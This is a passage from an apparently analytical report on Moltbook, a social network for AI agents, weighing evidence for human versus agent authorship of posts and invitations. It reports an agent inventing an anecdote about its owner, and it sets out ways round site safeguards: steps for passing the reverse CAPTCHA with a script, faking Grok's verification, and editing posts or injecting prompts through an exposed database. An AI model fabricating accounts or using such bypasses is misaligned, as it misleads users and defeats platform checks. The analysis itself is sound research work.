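The first term records whether the thread contains code. The comment quality score is based on the comments' length and sentiment. The last two terms record whether the code includes tests and whether it parses as Python. Yee and Koh counted a thread as a success if *Q* was at least 0.5. Eleven of the 164 threads (6.7%) succeeded.

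Yee and Koh then compared the 164 threads with technical threads by a single agent, matched for length and type of submolt. The collaborative threads scored 0.88 standard deviations lower, a large gap. They attribute the gap to the overhead of coordination, but warn that the collaborative threads may have dealt with harder problems.

The score is a poor test of joint work. A thread can reach 0.5 on code and syntax alone if one agent pastes in a valid Python program and two others only applaud. Threads may also fail when several agents build something together in an outside code repository or in a language other than Python. The successful threads averaged 21.0 participants, against 9.4 for the others, and Yee and Koh suggest that cooperation may need a critical mass. But a thread with more participants is also more likely to include one who posts code. The study also counts agents rather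 than owners, so three participants could belong to one person.

*Governance by Design* (2026), a paper on institutions for societies of agents, cites an earlier version of the study. It treats the 6.7% as statistically detectable coordination that falls short of robust cooperation, and proposes 25% as the level at which cooperation could support institutions. Even calling the 6.7% statistically detectable coordination is too generous, because the statistically significant result was that the collaborative threads did worse than the single-agent ones, and a thread can pass the 0.5 mark without any two agents having coordinated.

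### Minting commands

Token schemes accounted for far more posts than private channels or joint projects. Price and colleagues grouped the posts from Moltbook's first twelve days into topics with similar wording. Three of the ten largest topics consisted of commands to mint, or create, units of two tokens called CLAW and MBC-20. Together they contained 643 posts, about 9% of all the posts that fitted any topic. Token spam later increased so much that Papadopoulos and colleagues had to filter it out of their collection.

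A typical minting post contained little besides a fixed phrase such as "CLAW mint" and the address mbc20.xyz. The name MBC-20 resembles BRC-20, a format for Bitcoin tokens. Anyone can claim new BRC-20 units by publishing a line of text in a set form, and outside software keeps the tally. If MBC-20 worked the same way, an account only had to post the line to join.

Price and colleagues call CLAW and MBC-20 Moltbook's native tokens, but this does not establish that Moltbook issued them. It is also unclear who ran mbc20.xyz. Early holders of a token stood to gain if others joined and the price rose, but their names are unknown.

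If an account posts the minting command every half hour, a short program with the account's access key could be doing it without any language model. The owner might instead have added the command to HEARTBEAT.md, so that the agent posts it each time it wakes, or the agent might have copied it from someone else's minting post. The text is the same in all three cases, so the posts show only that accounts took up a script. Another account recruited the agent only in the third case, and even then the agent may have followed the instruction without any view on whether the token was worth having. To show persuasion, a researcher would need other evidence, such as an agent refusing to mint and then changing its mind after reading an argument.

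Posting times don't reliably distinguish agents from simple programs. Li found a cluster of 156 posts about minting CLAW and classed 64% of it as autonomous because the accounts posted at regular intervals, but a program on a timer posts as regularly as an agent on a heartbeat, and usually more so.

The same difficulty affects Yee and Koh's count of ideas that spread. They record a cascade whenever a sequence of two to five words appears in posts by at least two agents, and treat each later use as an adoption. They counted 8.6 million adoptions, about 95 per active agent. A copied minting command would count as an adoption no matter how it came to be posted.

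Identity codes are somewhat better evidence that accounts joined something. Price and colleagues found 193 posts in a topic made up mostly of messages verifying the poster's identity for Fomolt, a trading platform for agents. Each of these messages had its own code, which suggests a separate registration outside Moltbook. The code does not show whether the agent or its owner wanted the account.

### Coins, paid promotion and traded votes

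Some accounts promoted a particular coin. One called Shellraiser declared itself king and collected 316,416 upvotes, then the highest total on the site. That is more than the roughly 185,000 active agents counted later, and Scott Alexander concludes in Astral Codex Ten that the owner had found a way to manufacture votes. A Shellraiser coin soon showed a market value of $4.35 million, which Alexander did not believe. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of coins, so a few small trades can produce a large figure. Another account, donaldtrump, apparently promoted a coin in spam comments on hundreds of posts.

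Price and colleagues also found 14 accounts, with names such as XNO_Scout and XNO_Advocate_Bot, that promoted the existing cryptocurrency Nano in the same few submolts. The pattern is consistent with one person running a campaign, though 14 enthusiasts with one agent each might produce a similar pattern.

In the clearest exchange between agents, one offered $1 in cryptocurrency to any agent that reviewed a product and then posted about it. The product belonged to the agent's owner and was a system for paying agents to promote things. A few agents accepted, and at least one appears to have received the money. Alexander was willing to believe that it did so without a person's help, since the job was short and well defined.

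Of the token schemes, this offer came closest to recruitment. The invited agent had to act outside the thread, and its review was a paid advertisement that could bring in more agents. It is uncertain whether the reviewer had a different owner, or whether any agent joined after reading the review.

Other accounts tried to trade votes. Li found 118 identical posts headed "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans", all from accounts with very irregular posting times. The posts offered to swap upvotes, which raise an account's karma score. Moltbook publishes the number of votes on a post but not who cast them, so outsiders cannot check whether any accounts swapped votes as offered.

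Votes were worth more in the USDC contest. Bennett's *Altruist and Adversary*, Circle's account of how agents behaved there, reports vote-exchange schemes among the entrants. The 204 submissions received 1,851 votes, an average of about nine each, so a handful of traded votes could have lifted an average entry well above its rivals. Trading votes was a sensible way to compete for the prize, and an owner could have thought of it as easily as an agent.

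### What joining cost and who gained

| Invitation | What joining took | Who stood to gain | Known uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeConnect | Using an outside messaging app | eudaemon_0's owner, who made the app | One possible user |
| Strike of 1 March | Switching to another model for a day | No identifiable owner | Two promises |
| USDC contest | Building a project, or casting a vote | Circle, and the winners | 204 submissions, 1,851 votes |
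| Paid review | Writing a review and a post | The product's owner, and the reviewer | At least one apparent payment |
| CLAW and MBC-20 | Posting a fixed line of text | Early holders, names unknown | 643 posts by 8 February |
| Karma for Karma | Giving an upvote | Both accounts | Unknown |

Uptake differed partly because some requests took more effort than others. An agent can post a line of text in one action within a single heartbeat, but to join a strike it must remember a date a month away. Effort cannot be the only reason, because the USDC contest required more work than ClaudeConnect did and still attracted over 200 entries.

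Money fits the pattern of responses better. The contest, the paid review and the minting posts all offered participants something of value, and there is evidence that accounts responded to each. An agent's owner usually controls its wallet, and therefore its earnings. The invitations with the most uptake were thus the ones owners had the most reason to accept on their agents' behalf.

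## How people could write or direct agents' posts

An owner could get an agent to send or accept an invitation in several ways. Huamani (2026), in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*, quotes Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Stewart thought the site probably had a mix of posts by people, posts by AI, and posts by AI on topics people had chosen. In the last case, an owner can order a single post or write a persona file that shapes every post, and these have different consequences for recruitment.

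### Degrees of human involvement

| How the post or act comes about | If the inviting agent posted this way | If the invited agent joined this way |
|---|---|---|
| A person types it and sends it through the agent's account | A person did the inviting | No agent was recruited |
| The owner orders it, setting the subject or the wording | A person decided to invite, and the agent at most found the words | The owner was won over, and the agent carried out the decision |
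| The owner has written beliefs into a persona file, and the agent acts on its own schedule | The owner chose the cause, and the agent chose the moment and the audience | The invitation and the persona share the credit |
| The owner has set no cause, and the agent decides for itself | An agent did the inviting | An agent was recruited |

A person may write an invitation, and an agent with another owner may read it at its next heartbeat and install the skill unprompted. In that case a person has recruited an agent. If the new member then invites others without being told to, agents are recruiting agents, even if a person wrote the first post. Proof that rk dictated the founding post of the Church of Molt would therefore not show how the 42 others joined.

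Persona files produce the hardest cases. Suppose an owner's SOUL.md describes the agent as a spiritual seeker, and the agent joins the church after reading a post. The post prompted it to join, but the persona had already inclined it to do so. An experimenter could separate the two influences by showing the same post to agents with and without the persona, but outsiders watching Moltbook cannot. *When Agents Talk* argues that even when owners write such personas, instructions from many owners can combine, once agents respond to one another, into "outcomes that no single human directly controls".

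Even an agent that chooses what to post draws on its training. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told the Associated Press that an agent instructed only to post something on Moltbook will write what looks like a Reddit comment full of AI clichés. Models learn from Reddit posts and science fiction about AI, so an agent could call for a secret society of machines without a person suggesting it.

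Some commentators attribute nearly everything on Moltbook to human direction. *On Moltbook* (2026), a post by the security expert Bruce Schneier on his blog Schneier on Security, quotes Cobus Greyling of the software firm Kore.ai, who told MIT Technology Review that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". Kai Nicol-Schwarz of CNBC reported on 2 February that people appeared to direct each post and comment explicitly.

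OpenClaw's heartbeat prompts the agent on a timer, and the agent can then post without any message from its owner, so Greyling's claim of explicit human direction is not true of every post. Greyling is right that people set the agents up and give them their general instructions. But if that counts as explicit direction, every post is human-directed by definition, and the phrase no longer distinguishes a post the owner dictated from one the owner didn't prompt.

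### Typing a post by hand

To post without an agent, a person needs only the account's access key, which the agent stores on the owner's computer, and a program that sends text to Moltbook's API.

Reece Rogers, a reporter at Wired, copied the commands that Moltbook gives to agents, ran them from his own computer, and posted on the site as a supposed agent. He published the result on 3 February. BGR's *New Social Media Site Showed AI Plotting The Singularity* cites his test alongside the findings of the security firm Wiz. In its report *Hacking Moltbook*, Wiz also published a plain web request that created an "agent" post, and found that the site could not distinguish an AI from "a human with a script".

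In *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, an article for The Verge, Field (2026) quotes the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly on the difficulty of telling where a post came from: "it's coming through an API, so who knows what generated it". The Boston radio station WBUR (2026) also describes people who own several bots and prompt them to talk to one another, which makes a topic more visible.

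Scripts also leave traces that ordinary agents are unlikely to produce. *When Agents Talk* identified two spam campaigns that published thousands of posts within minutes, peaking at about 5,000 in one minute. If no account posted twice in that minute, about one in eight of the roughly 39,500 accounts in the 17-day dataset would have had to post during it. Agents that wake at scattered times would not do that, so a central program very probably sent the posts. However, most invitations came one at a time, and a single post typed by hand leaves no such trace.

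### Ordering a post

Telling an agent what to post is easier than sending a web request, because owners already talk to their agents through chat apps. The Daily Dot's *Is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, actually real?* reported that developers and cryptocurrency influencers had shared screenshots in which they told their agents exactly what to post. The agent then sends the post with its usual software, often in its usual prose, and Moltbook readers don't see the owner's instruction.

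A personal story in a post doesn't prove that the agent's owner was involved in the post. *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026) quotes a user whose agent had posted about a conversation with "its human". The user said that the conversation never happened and that the agent had never interacted with him. If so, the agent made up the story. The user guessed, without counting, that 90% of the anecdotes on Moltbook were also made up.

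Astral Codex Ten, by contrast, describes an agent's story that had outside support. The agent, called Emma, told a story about something it had done the previous year. Scott Alexander suspected that Emma had made it up, because OpenClaw was first publicly released only at the very end of December. Other agents on the site doubted the story too. Emma replied that its owner had confirmed the story on Reddit. Alexander found the comment, which was eight months old and named the assistant as Emma.

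Alexander could not work out how the agent knew. The owner might have suggested the post, or might have copied an older assistant's notes into the new agent's files, in which case the agent could have told the story unprompted. Both explanations fit everything he could see, even though this post came with far more evidence than most.

Alexander called human-written material on the site "humanslop" and suggested looking for it with software that detects AI-written text. Such software might identify a post that a person typed, but it cannot show whether an owner told an agent to post, because a model writes the text either way. Li used posting times instead.

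### Tracing the viral screenshots

Most people first saw Moltbook through screenshots on X. Stewart investigated the three most widely shared screenshots of agents discussing private communication. 9to5Mac's *‘Reddit for bots’ Moltbook (probably) isn’t being used to plot an AI* quotes his finding that two were linked to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps and the third showed a post that does not exist. Brown adds that one of the two proposed a language for agents, and that the agent's owner was promoting an app for messages between AIs.

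Several outlets reported this finding, but the published evidence on these three screenshots comes from Stewart's search alone. Stewart is the source for The Verge's link between prominent accounts and people with something to promote, and for the report in Fortune (2026) of a researcher who checked the screenshots. 9to5Mac, citing The Verge, writes that O'Reilly "agrees" with Stewart. In The Verge's article, O'Reilly says only that he suspected people of scripting some viral posts, and Field notes that he had not yet investigated.

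If nobody ever published the missing post on Moltbook, no agent read it there and it recruited no one. But Brown writes only that it "may have never existed", and somebody could have deleted it before Stewart looked.

For the other two, Stewart established who owned the agents and what the owners stood to gain, but not who composed the text. The owner could have typed it or told the agent to write it. An agent that knew about its owner's app from their chats could also have promoted it unasked, as Alexander suggested of eudaemon_0. Stewart told The Verge only that people seemed to have written or at least directed some of the viral posts.

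The word "fake" does not distinguish between these cases. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shared a post calling for spaces where people could not watch the agents talk. According to Business Today (2026), MIT Technology Review found that a person pretending to be a bot had written it. Platformer says the screenshots Karpathy shared "turned out to be fake", and uses the same word for an image that appeared to show an agent publishing its owner's credit card details.

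An invented image could influence only people on X, but a post typed by a person could recruit agents. If a person published the call for private spaces on Moltbook, agents could have fetched it, believed it and acted on it without knowing that the recruiter was human.

### The exposed database

A person normally needs control of an agent's account to write a post or tell the agent to write one. But until late evening on 31 January (UTC), a stranger could get the access key to any agent's account because Moltbook's database was open to the public.

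Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. A website built on Supabase normally includes a public key in the code that every visitor's browser downloads. Rules called row-level security limit what someone with the key can see or change. Moltbook had not set up these rules, so anyone who copied the key from the page's code could query the whole database.

O'Reilly and Wiz found the flaw independently. The technology news site 404 Media reported O'Reilly's discovery on 31 January, and Wiz published its own report on 2 February. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* (2026), O'Reilly had offered to help Schlicht fix the problem and then heard nothing for a day. He said two database commands would have fixed it.

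Wiz could read about 4.75 million records. They included:

- the access keys of all registered agents, about 1.5 million
- the codes that tied agents to their owners
- 35,000 email addresses
- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts.

The flaw also let visitors change the data. Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the site closed public access to the agents' keys at 23:29. Wiz then found it could still edit any post. Moltbook blocked that at 00:44 on 1 February and closed the last exposed tables at 01:00.

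What the flaw made possible is much broader than what anyone is known to have done with it.

| What the flaw allowed | What is known to have happened |
|---|---|
| Taking over any agent's account and posting in its name | 404 Media changed O'Reilly's account, with his permission |
| Rewriting any post on the site | Wiz replaced the text of a post with a notice that it was testing the flaw |
| Reading agents' private messages | Wiz read some during its review and later deleted the data |

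None of these uses was an attempt to recruit agents. The short list of known uses is weak evidence that nobody else used the flaw, because an intruder with a valid key looks exactly like the agent. Tech Newsday fairly concludes that no one can know how many posts came from third parties. Some readers took this to mean that many did, but no evidence supports that.

The Church of Molt's founding post of 29 January was on the site while strangers could still edit posts. Someone could have altered it, or added an install command or a prompt injection to a popular thread. Researchers could look for such edits by comparing copies of a post saved before and after 1 February.

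The private messages might have been the best record of one agent recruiting another. Wiz reported on the passwords and keys in them, but did not say how many messages contained invitations. If the table behind Wiz's figure was complete, agents had held only 4,060 private conversations on Moltbook by the end of January, so at most that many could have included an invitation.

O'Reilly also got Moltbook to accept his account as belonging to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, without using the database. He registered the account, received a verification code, and talked to Grok on X until it posted the code. Anyone who can get the right text posted from an X account can become a verified owner on Moltbook, even if they don't run that X account.

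### How many agents each owner had

Wiz divided 1.5 million agents by about 17,000 owners and arrived at 88 agents per owner. It concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

The average does not support that conclusion, because it divides all registrations, including the many that nobody had claimed, by the number of people who had claimed an agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues found almost no X account with more than one claimed agent. Both results can be true if a few people used scripts to create most of the registrations and never claimed them.

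Gal Nagli, head of threat exposure at Wiz, wrote on X that he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent, as eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* reports. Huamani attributes a figure of 1 million to him. Nagli may have registered more accounts after his first announcement, or one of the figures may be wrong. Nagli is the only source for both figures, but either is feasible because Wiz found no limit on the rate of registrations.

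Excluding Nagli's accounts lowers the average considerably. Without 500,000 of them, the remaining million registrations come to about 59 per owner. Without a million, the average is about 29. The site grew from roughly 33,000 agents on 30 January to 1.5 million by 1 February. If Nagli registered his accounts within those days, he produced at least a third of that growth.

Most mass-registered accounts probably never posted and so recruited nobody, but they could still serve as an audience. Half a million registrations in a week is nearly one a second. At that rate, a founder who wanted instant converts could have created 63 accounts in little more than a minute.

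Spare accounts could also vote. Wiz published the database record of an agent called KingMolt, which had 502,223 karma and 18 followers. An agent with a real following would be unlikely to have so much karma and so few followers. Votes influence which posts agents see, so someone who could fake votes could get an invitation seen by other owners' agents without first persuading any of them.

### The test meant to admit only AI

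In February Moltbook added a test for anyone submitting a post. It was a reverse CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out humans instead of bots. News outlets had described the test by 18 February, a week before Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in the site's instruction files.

The account receives a lobster-themed arithmetic problem in garbled text and has a short time to answer. A language model can read the text quickly, but most people would run out of time.

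A person can get past it as follows:

1. The person writes a post and submits it with the account's access key.
2. Moltbook returns the puzzle.
3. A script passes the puzzle to a language model, which solves it.
4. The script sends back the answer in time, and the person's text appears on the site.

The test checks whether the account has access to a language model when it posts, not who wrote the post. *When Agents Talk* notes that people can also solve the puzzle by hand. An owner who tells an agent what to post doesn't need to get around the test, because the agent takes it and passes.

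The puzzle should still stop the simplest methods, such as a program that posts a minting command every half hour, until the program's author connects it to a model. The data on spam bursts of up to 5,000 posts a minute end on 13 February, before the puzzle is known to have been in use, so the bursts aren't evidence that it failed. The founding of the Church of Molt and the famous calls for private channels came even earlier, so the puzzle can't help establish who wrote those posts.

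### From possible to actual authorship

Rogers, O'Reilly and Wiz proved that people could post as agents, but their tests do not show who wrote any other post. For example, neither the tests nor the site's rules establish whether a person or an agent wrote "The humans are screenshotting us".

Platformer cites the volume of posts, more than 124,000 in the first days, as evidence that agents wrote much of the site. This evidence is weaker than it seems. The total averages about seven posts for each of the 17,000 owners, which people could have typed themselves, and a script could have produced any number.

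Alexander's experiment is better evidence. He connected his own agent to Moltbook, and it wrote posts much like the others. Platformer adds that Claude, the model behind many of the agents, was already known to drift into talking about consciousness when instances of it talk to each other. An agent can therefore write a typical Moltbook post without a human author. But Alexander tried only one agent, and he chose to connect it to Moltbook.

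The viral screenshots don't represent the rest of the site well. Stewart examined three images, while Moltbook had more than 10,000 posts by 30 January. People share what alarms or amuses them, and forgers and marketers gain most from posts that many people see. So human involvement was probably more common in viral posts than in routine ones about memory files or debugging.

Invitations fall somewhere between the two. Many had someone who obviously stood to benefit, such as the maker of a messaging app or the holder of a token, so it is more plausible that an owner ordered them than that an owner ordered a post about debugging. Such a motive is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the owner gave an order.

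Moltbook's server logs could settle some of the cases. An intruder using a stolen key would normally have connected from a different internet address than the agent did, and the logs may show that. They would be less useful for detecting posts written by an agent's owner, because owners usually type on the same computer that the agent runs on.

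## Estimating human involvement from posting times

Moltbook's server logs are private, but every post has a public timestamp. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li used these timestamps to estimate how many accounts were under human influence. The method assumes that the heartbeat makes an agent post at steady intervals and that a person's prompts make the intervals less regular. If the method worked, it would help researchers determine who wrote an invitation, even if the owner didn't cooperate.

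### The formula and the result

For each account, Li put the posts in order of time, measured the gap between each post and the next, and calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV):

*CoV* = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

Four gaps of 4 hours each between posts give a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but a CoV of 1.30. If posts arrive at random moments, the CoV is about 1, so a value well above 1 means that an account posts in bursts with long silences in between. The calculation excludes comments because an agent can reply as soon as another agent mentions it, whatever its timer is set to.

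Li treats a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. The current version of the paper, dated 12 February 2026, draws on 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Of these agents, 9,838 had posted at least five times, enough for a score.

| CoV | Category | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
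| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

This measure classified 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with a score as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced, and 29.9% as in between. *When Agents Talk* cites the result as an estimate that most active accounts "may involve human influence". But only 17.6% of the agents in the data had a score, and only 9.6% were classified as human-influenced. An agent that read an invitation, joined and posted about it twice would have no score.

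The methods section describes a smaller dataset of 91,792 posts, ending on 5 February. Li scored 7,807 accounts in it that had at least three posts, and classed 26.5% as autonomous and 36.9% as human-influenced. Li attributes the higher human share in the later analysis to the longer period and to leaving out comments. Raising the minimum from three posts to five probably contributed too, because three posts have only two gaps between them, and the CoV of two gaps cannot exceed 1.0 on the usual formula, or 1.41 on the small-sample version.

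The paper mixes results from both datasets, and some of its numbers are inconsistent with each other. Li says that the work took less than two weeks, relied heavily on AI coding tools, and may still contain errors.

### How a punctual agent gets an irregular score

Suppose an agent wakes every *T* hours and posts with probability *p* each time, regardless of what it did before. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*. Multiplying both by *T* converts them to hours, and *T* cancels in the ratio:

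*CoV* = √(1 − *p*)

An agent scores below 0.5 only if it posts at more than 75% of its wake-ups. Moltbook's checklist made posting optional, and an agent that posts at half of its wake-ups scores 0.71. With so few gaps, the score also depends on luck. One in 15 agents that post half the time would have four equal gaps between their first five posts, and therefore a CoV of zero.

Skipped visits cannot explain the 54.8% on their own, because the CoV they produce, √(1 − *p*), never exceeds 1. Interruptions can push it above 1. If an agent posts every 4 hours for 20 gaps and then falls silent for 44 hours, the length Li gives for Moltbook's shutdown, its 21 gaps have a mean of 5.90 hours and a standard deviation of 8.52 hours. Its CoV is therefore 1.44, and the agent would be classified as human-influenced because of a single gap.

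A longer record does little to correct this. An agent that posted every 4 hours for fourteen days, apart from the shutdown, would have 73 regular gaps and still score 1.02. An agent that posted once a day would score below 0.5, because it would miss only a post or two during the shutdown.

This problem affects real accounts only if Li included the gap caused by the shutdown when calculating the scores. The methods section does not mention removing it. Li has published the code, so other researchers could check this and recalculate the scores without the gap.

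The larger dataset also covers several days after 5 February, when Moltbook shortened the recommended interval from four hours to 30 minutes. It has 135,146 more posts than the dataset that ended that day, so more than half of its posts probably date from after the change. An agent that followed both recommendations would have changed its interval partway through the larger dataset.

The table applies the formula to these cases and to two others.

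| Posting pattern | What triggers the posts | CoV | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 4 hours without fail | Timer | 0 | Autonomous |
| Every 4 hours, with half of the visits skipped at random | Timer | 0.71 | In between |
| At 9:00, 13:00 and 17:00 each day, while the owner's laptop is open | Timer | 0.71 | In between |
| Every 4 hours for 20 gaps, then every half hour for 60 gaps | Timer | 1.10 | Human-influenced |
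| Every 4 hours for 20 gaps, then a 44-hour shutdown | Timer | 1.44 | Human-influenced |
| Once a day at breakfast, missing one day in five at random | A person | 0.45 | Autonomous |

Li acknowledges that a person could schedule prompts at regular times, but argues that keeping up a steady four-hour rhythm would take sustained effort. With a scheduling program it takes almost no effort, and as the last row shows, a daily habit of prompting an agent is enough to make it pass as autonomous.

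The CoV also discards information that could separate some of these cases. An agent that skips visits at random leaves gaps close to 4, 8 or 12 hours, a pattern that someone prompting on impulse would be unlikely to produce. The CoV measures only how much the gaps vary, so an account that posts every seven minutes scores as low as one that follows the heartbeat.

### Automated accounts with irregular timing

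Agents that researchers ran themselves also had irregular schedules. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, a 20-minute timer should have produced 504 sessions per agent in a week, but each agent completed only about 400. If the missing sessions fell at random, an agent would have had to post in almost 95% of its completed sessions to count as autonomous.

Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the same ratio for the 100 most active agents that were still running in early March. They counted anything above 0.7 as irregular, and 99 of the 100 agents scored well above that. These accounts were plainly automated, since most of them typically acted again within four minutes. The busiest had performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them.

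Unlike Li, Zerhoudi and colleagues included comments and used a lower threshold, so their test is not a direct replication. Their 100 accounts are also unusual because many sent rapid bursts of messages and then went quiet, which looks more like a script working through a list than an agent waking on a heartbeat. A person may have written that script and every message in it. The finding therefore shows that irregular timing doesn't mean a person triggered each post by hand, but it doesn't show who decided what the posts would say.

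In *Autoreflection*, a philosophical study of Moltbook agents, Lewis (2026) instead measured writing speed, dividing the length of each post or comment by the time since the account's previous one. Text that appears faster than anyone can type points to software, even if the account posts at irregular times.

Another difficulty is that many authors posted much faster than a four-hour heartbeat would allow. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) found that 14,122 of 34,905 authors, about 40%, exceeded 10 posts an hour at some point in the first twelve days. Most authors wrote fewer than ten posts in total, so many of these rates must come from short bursts.

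Brach and colleagues also cite a finding by Zhang, Mei and colleagues that activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe, which they take as a sign that people often triggered the posts. The peak could equally arise because people's computers were on during those hours, since the heartbeat stops when a laptop goes to sleep. An agent that posts every half hour from 9:00 to 17:00 and then stops until morning has a CoV of 2.58, which is very irregular, even if its owner never mentions Moltbook to it.

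### The shutdown as a test of the method

Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, so the main test was the shutdown, after which existing agents needed a new access key to post. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first and that the timing categories therefore reflect real differences in human involvement.

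The formula alone could produce this difference. For an account that posted before the shutdown and again just after it, the shutdown counts as one long gap between posts, which can push even an agent that posts at regular intervals above 1.0. The overall figure also includes accounts without this gap, because they stopped before the shutdown or started after it. If Li left the shutdown in the calculation, returning accounts would look more irregular than the rest even if nobody had prompted any of them. The difference is almost certainly not due to chance (*P* < 10⁻¹¹⁷), but a difference caused by the formula would be just as statistically significant.

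The test is also weak because every returning agent needed its owner's help to reconnect, so the first accounts to return belonged to the most attentive owners. An attentive owner might write every post, or might reconnect the agent within minutes and then leave it alone for a week.

The conclusion that human-operated agents returned first also conflicts with Li's argument that the themes which faded after the restart had depended on people. That argument holds only if heartbeat agents resumed before their operators re-engaged. The paper also reports that 47.9% of activity in the burst after the restart was autonomous. That figure cannot cover the same accounts in the same six hours as the 87.7% irregular share, which leaves at most 12.3% for everything else.

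The dates of the shutdown are also uncertain. Li says it lasted about 44 hours but gives times almost 68 hours apart, from 17:35 UTC on 31 January to 13:25 UTC on 3 February. In the introduction, Li says the site went offline on 1 February, which would fit 44 hours. With a gap of 68 hours, the punctual agent in the example would score 1.93 instead of 1.44.

Some accounts were active in the middle of the shutdown. Li's data include 101 comments that four accounts posted on 2 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February. Either the shutdown was shorter than Li thought, or it did not affect every account. Either way, the data do not divide as cleanly into periods before the shutdown and after the restart as Li assumes.

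### Content and ownership

If people were behind the irregular accounts, other signs of human involvement should be more common among them. Li looked for promotional language, phrases reporting a completed task, and strained references to being an AI. Neither these signs nor the characteristics of the owners' X accounts, such as having no followers, were associated with timing (*P* = 0.20 and *P* = 0.42, respectively). The strength of association was 0.04 in both cases, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

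Li responds that timing and content capture different aspects of human involvement. An owner may schedule advertisements at regular hours, or prompt an agent at irregular times to write about philosophy. Li may be right, and the content check on the larger dataset was crude because it searched the text for patterns without using a language model. But if the two measures are independent, neither can confirm the other.

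According to the discussion section, timing, content and ownership converge, which contradicts the null results. The section also states that random variation in timing would show "no systematic relationship with content or owner profiles". By that standard, the null results are evidence against the method. The evidence given for convergence is that the share of owners with throwaway X accounts rose from 18.3% among the most regular agents to 28.5% among the most irregular. These figures probably come from the earlier analysis and were not updated when the larger dataset showed no relationship.

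### The first posters of six viral themes

Li next searched for the first post or comment on each of six viral themes and looked up the timing category of the account that posted it.

| Theme | Timing of the first poster | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | Probably human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Very irregular | Probably human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Very irregular | Probably human-seeded |
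| Hostility to humans | Mixed (CoV 0.881) | Probably human-seeded |
| "My human" | Too few posts | Suggested by Moltbook |
| Secret language | Too few posts | Mixed |

The abstract says four themes came from accounts with irregular timing, but in the results only three did. The fourth, hostility to humans, came from an account in the middle category. Li included it because the theme's share of posts fell from 0.43% before the shutdown to 0.14% after the restart.

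Chance could easily explain why no theme began with a clearly autonomous account, a finding Li puts much weight on. Only four of the six first posters had a timing category, and only 15.3% of all scored accounts were autonomous. Four scored accounts picked at random would include no autonomous one about 51% of the time, and at least three would be irregular about 39% of the time.

The four accounts were also not a random sample. All of them posted on their theme before the shutdown, so any that continued after the restart had a long gap in their posting history. That gap made early users more likely to look human-influenced, whatever their owners did.

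These accounts may not have started the themes, because the earliest keyword match may be an ordinary use of a common word. The consciousness search included "awareness" and "existence", and the hostility search included "humans are" and "obsolete". The earliest match for consciousness was a post on 28 January at 19:25 UTC about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. Li thinks its sophistication suggests careful human writing, but a language model can easily write such a post.

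An account called Dominus raised the subject more directly 69 minutes later, in the site's seventh post, asking whether running a "learning loop" meant that it was experiencing something or only executing instructions. Lewis found that the same account posted a 601-character comment that night 0.43 seconds after its previous one. That is too fast for a person to type, so software must have sent the comments.

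Such signatures show that nobody was typing the comments live, but they don't rule out human puppeteering, although Lewis describes them as doing so. Dominus's owner could still have told the agent to discuss consciousness, or a script could have sent text that someone had prepared. The signatures also show that an automated account was among the earliest and most visible participants in a theme Li calls human-seeded.

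OpenClaw may also have encouraged the theme. Lewis quotes its standard SOUL.md template, which in July 2026 began, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." If the January version was similar, an agent could have started posting about its own nature because of a file that neither it nor its owner had written.

The changes in the themes after the restart also don't show whether humans were behind them. In the current version of the paper, Li calls the 2.47-fold fall for "my human" the largest of the six, but also reports a 3.05-fold fall for hostility to humans. The secret language theme rose slightly (a before-to-after ratio of 0.96), which Li takes as a sign that it could spread without human effort. But owners had to reconnect every agent, so the theme may have lasted only because the owners of the agents posting about it reconnected them.

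### Topics that Moltbook suggested

In its instruction file, Moltbook suggested that agents post about something they had helped their human with, ask for advice on a tricky problem, or start a discussion about life as an agent. An agent that followed one of these suggestions would be posting without a request from its owner, but the topic would have come from the site's operators.

Li found that 2,833 of 91,792 posts, or 3.09%, matched one of the suggestions:

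- 2,019 were about life as an AI
- 521 were about helping a human
- 293 asked for advice on a problem.

This search required fairly specific phrases, so it gives a low estimate of the file's influence. The words "my human" and close variants were much more common, appearing in 17.2% of posts before the shutdown. Li attributes them to the instruction file, although the suggestion says "your human". Agents could easily have changed "your" to "my", but they could also have picked up the phrase from other posts.

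Posts that matched a suggestion received an average of 72.88 upvotes, compared with 17.53 for other posts. The two groups averaged almost the same number of comments, 23.47 and 23.30. Li also used a language model to rate how natural the posts were on a five-point scale, and those that matched a suggestion scored slightly higher, at 4.76 compared with 4.28.

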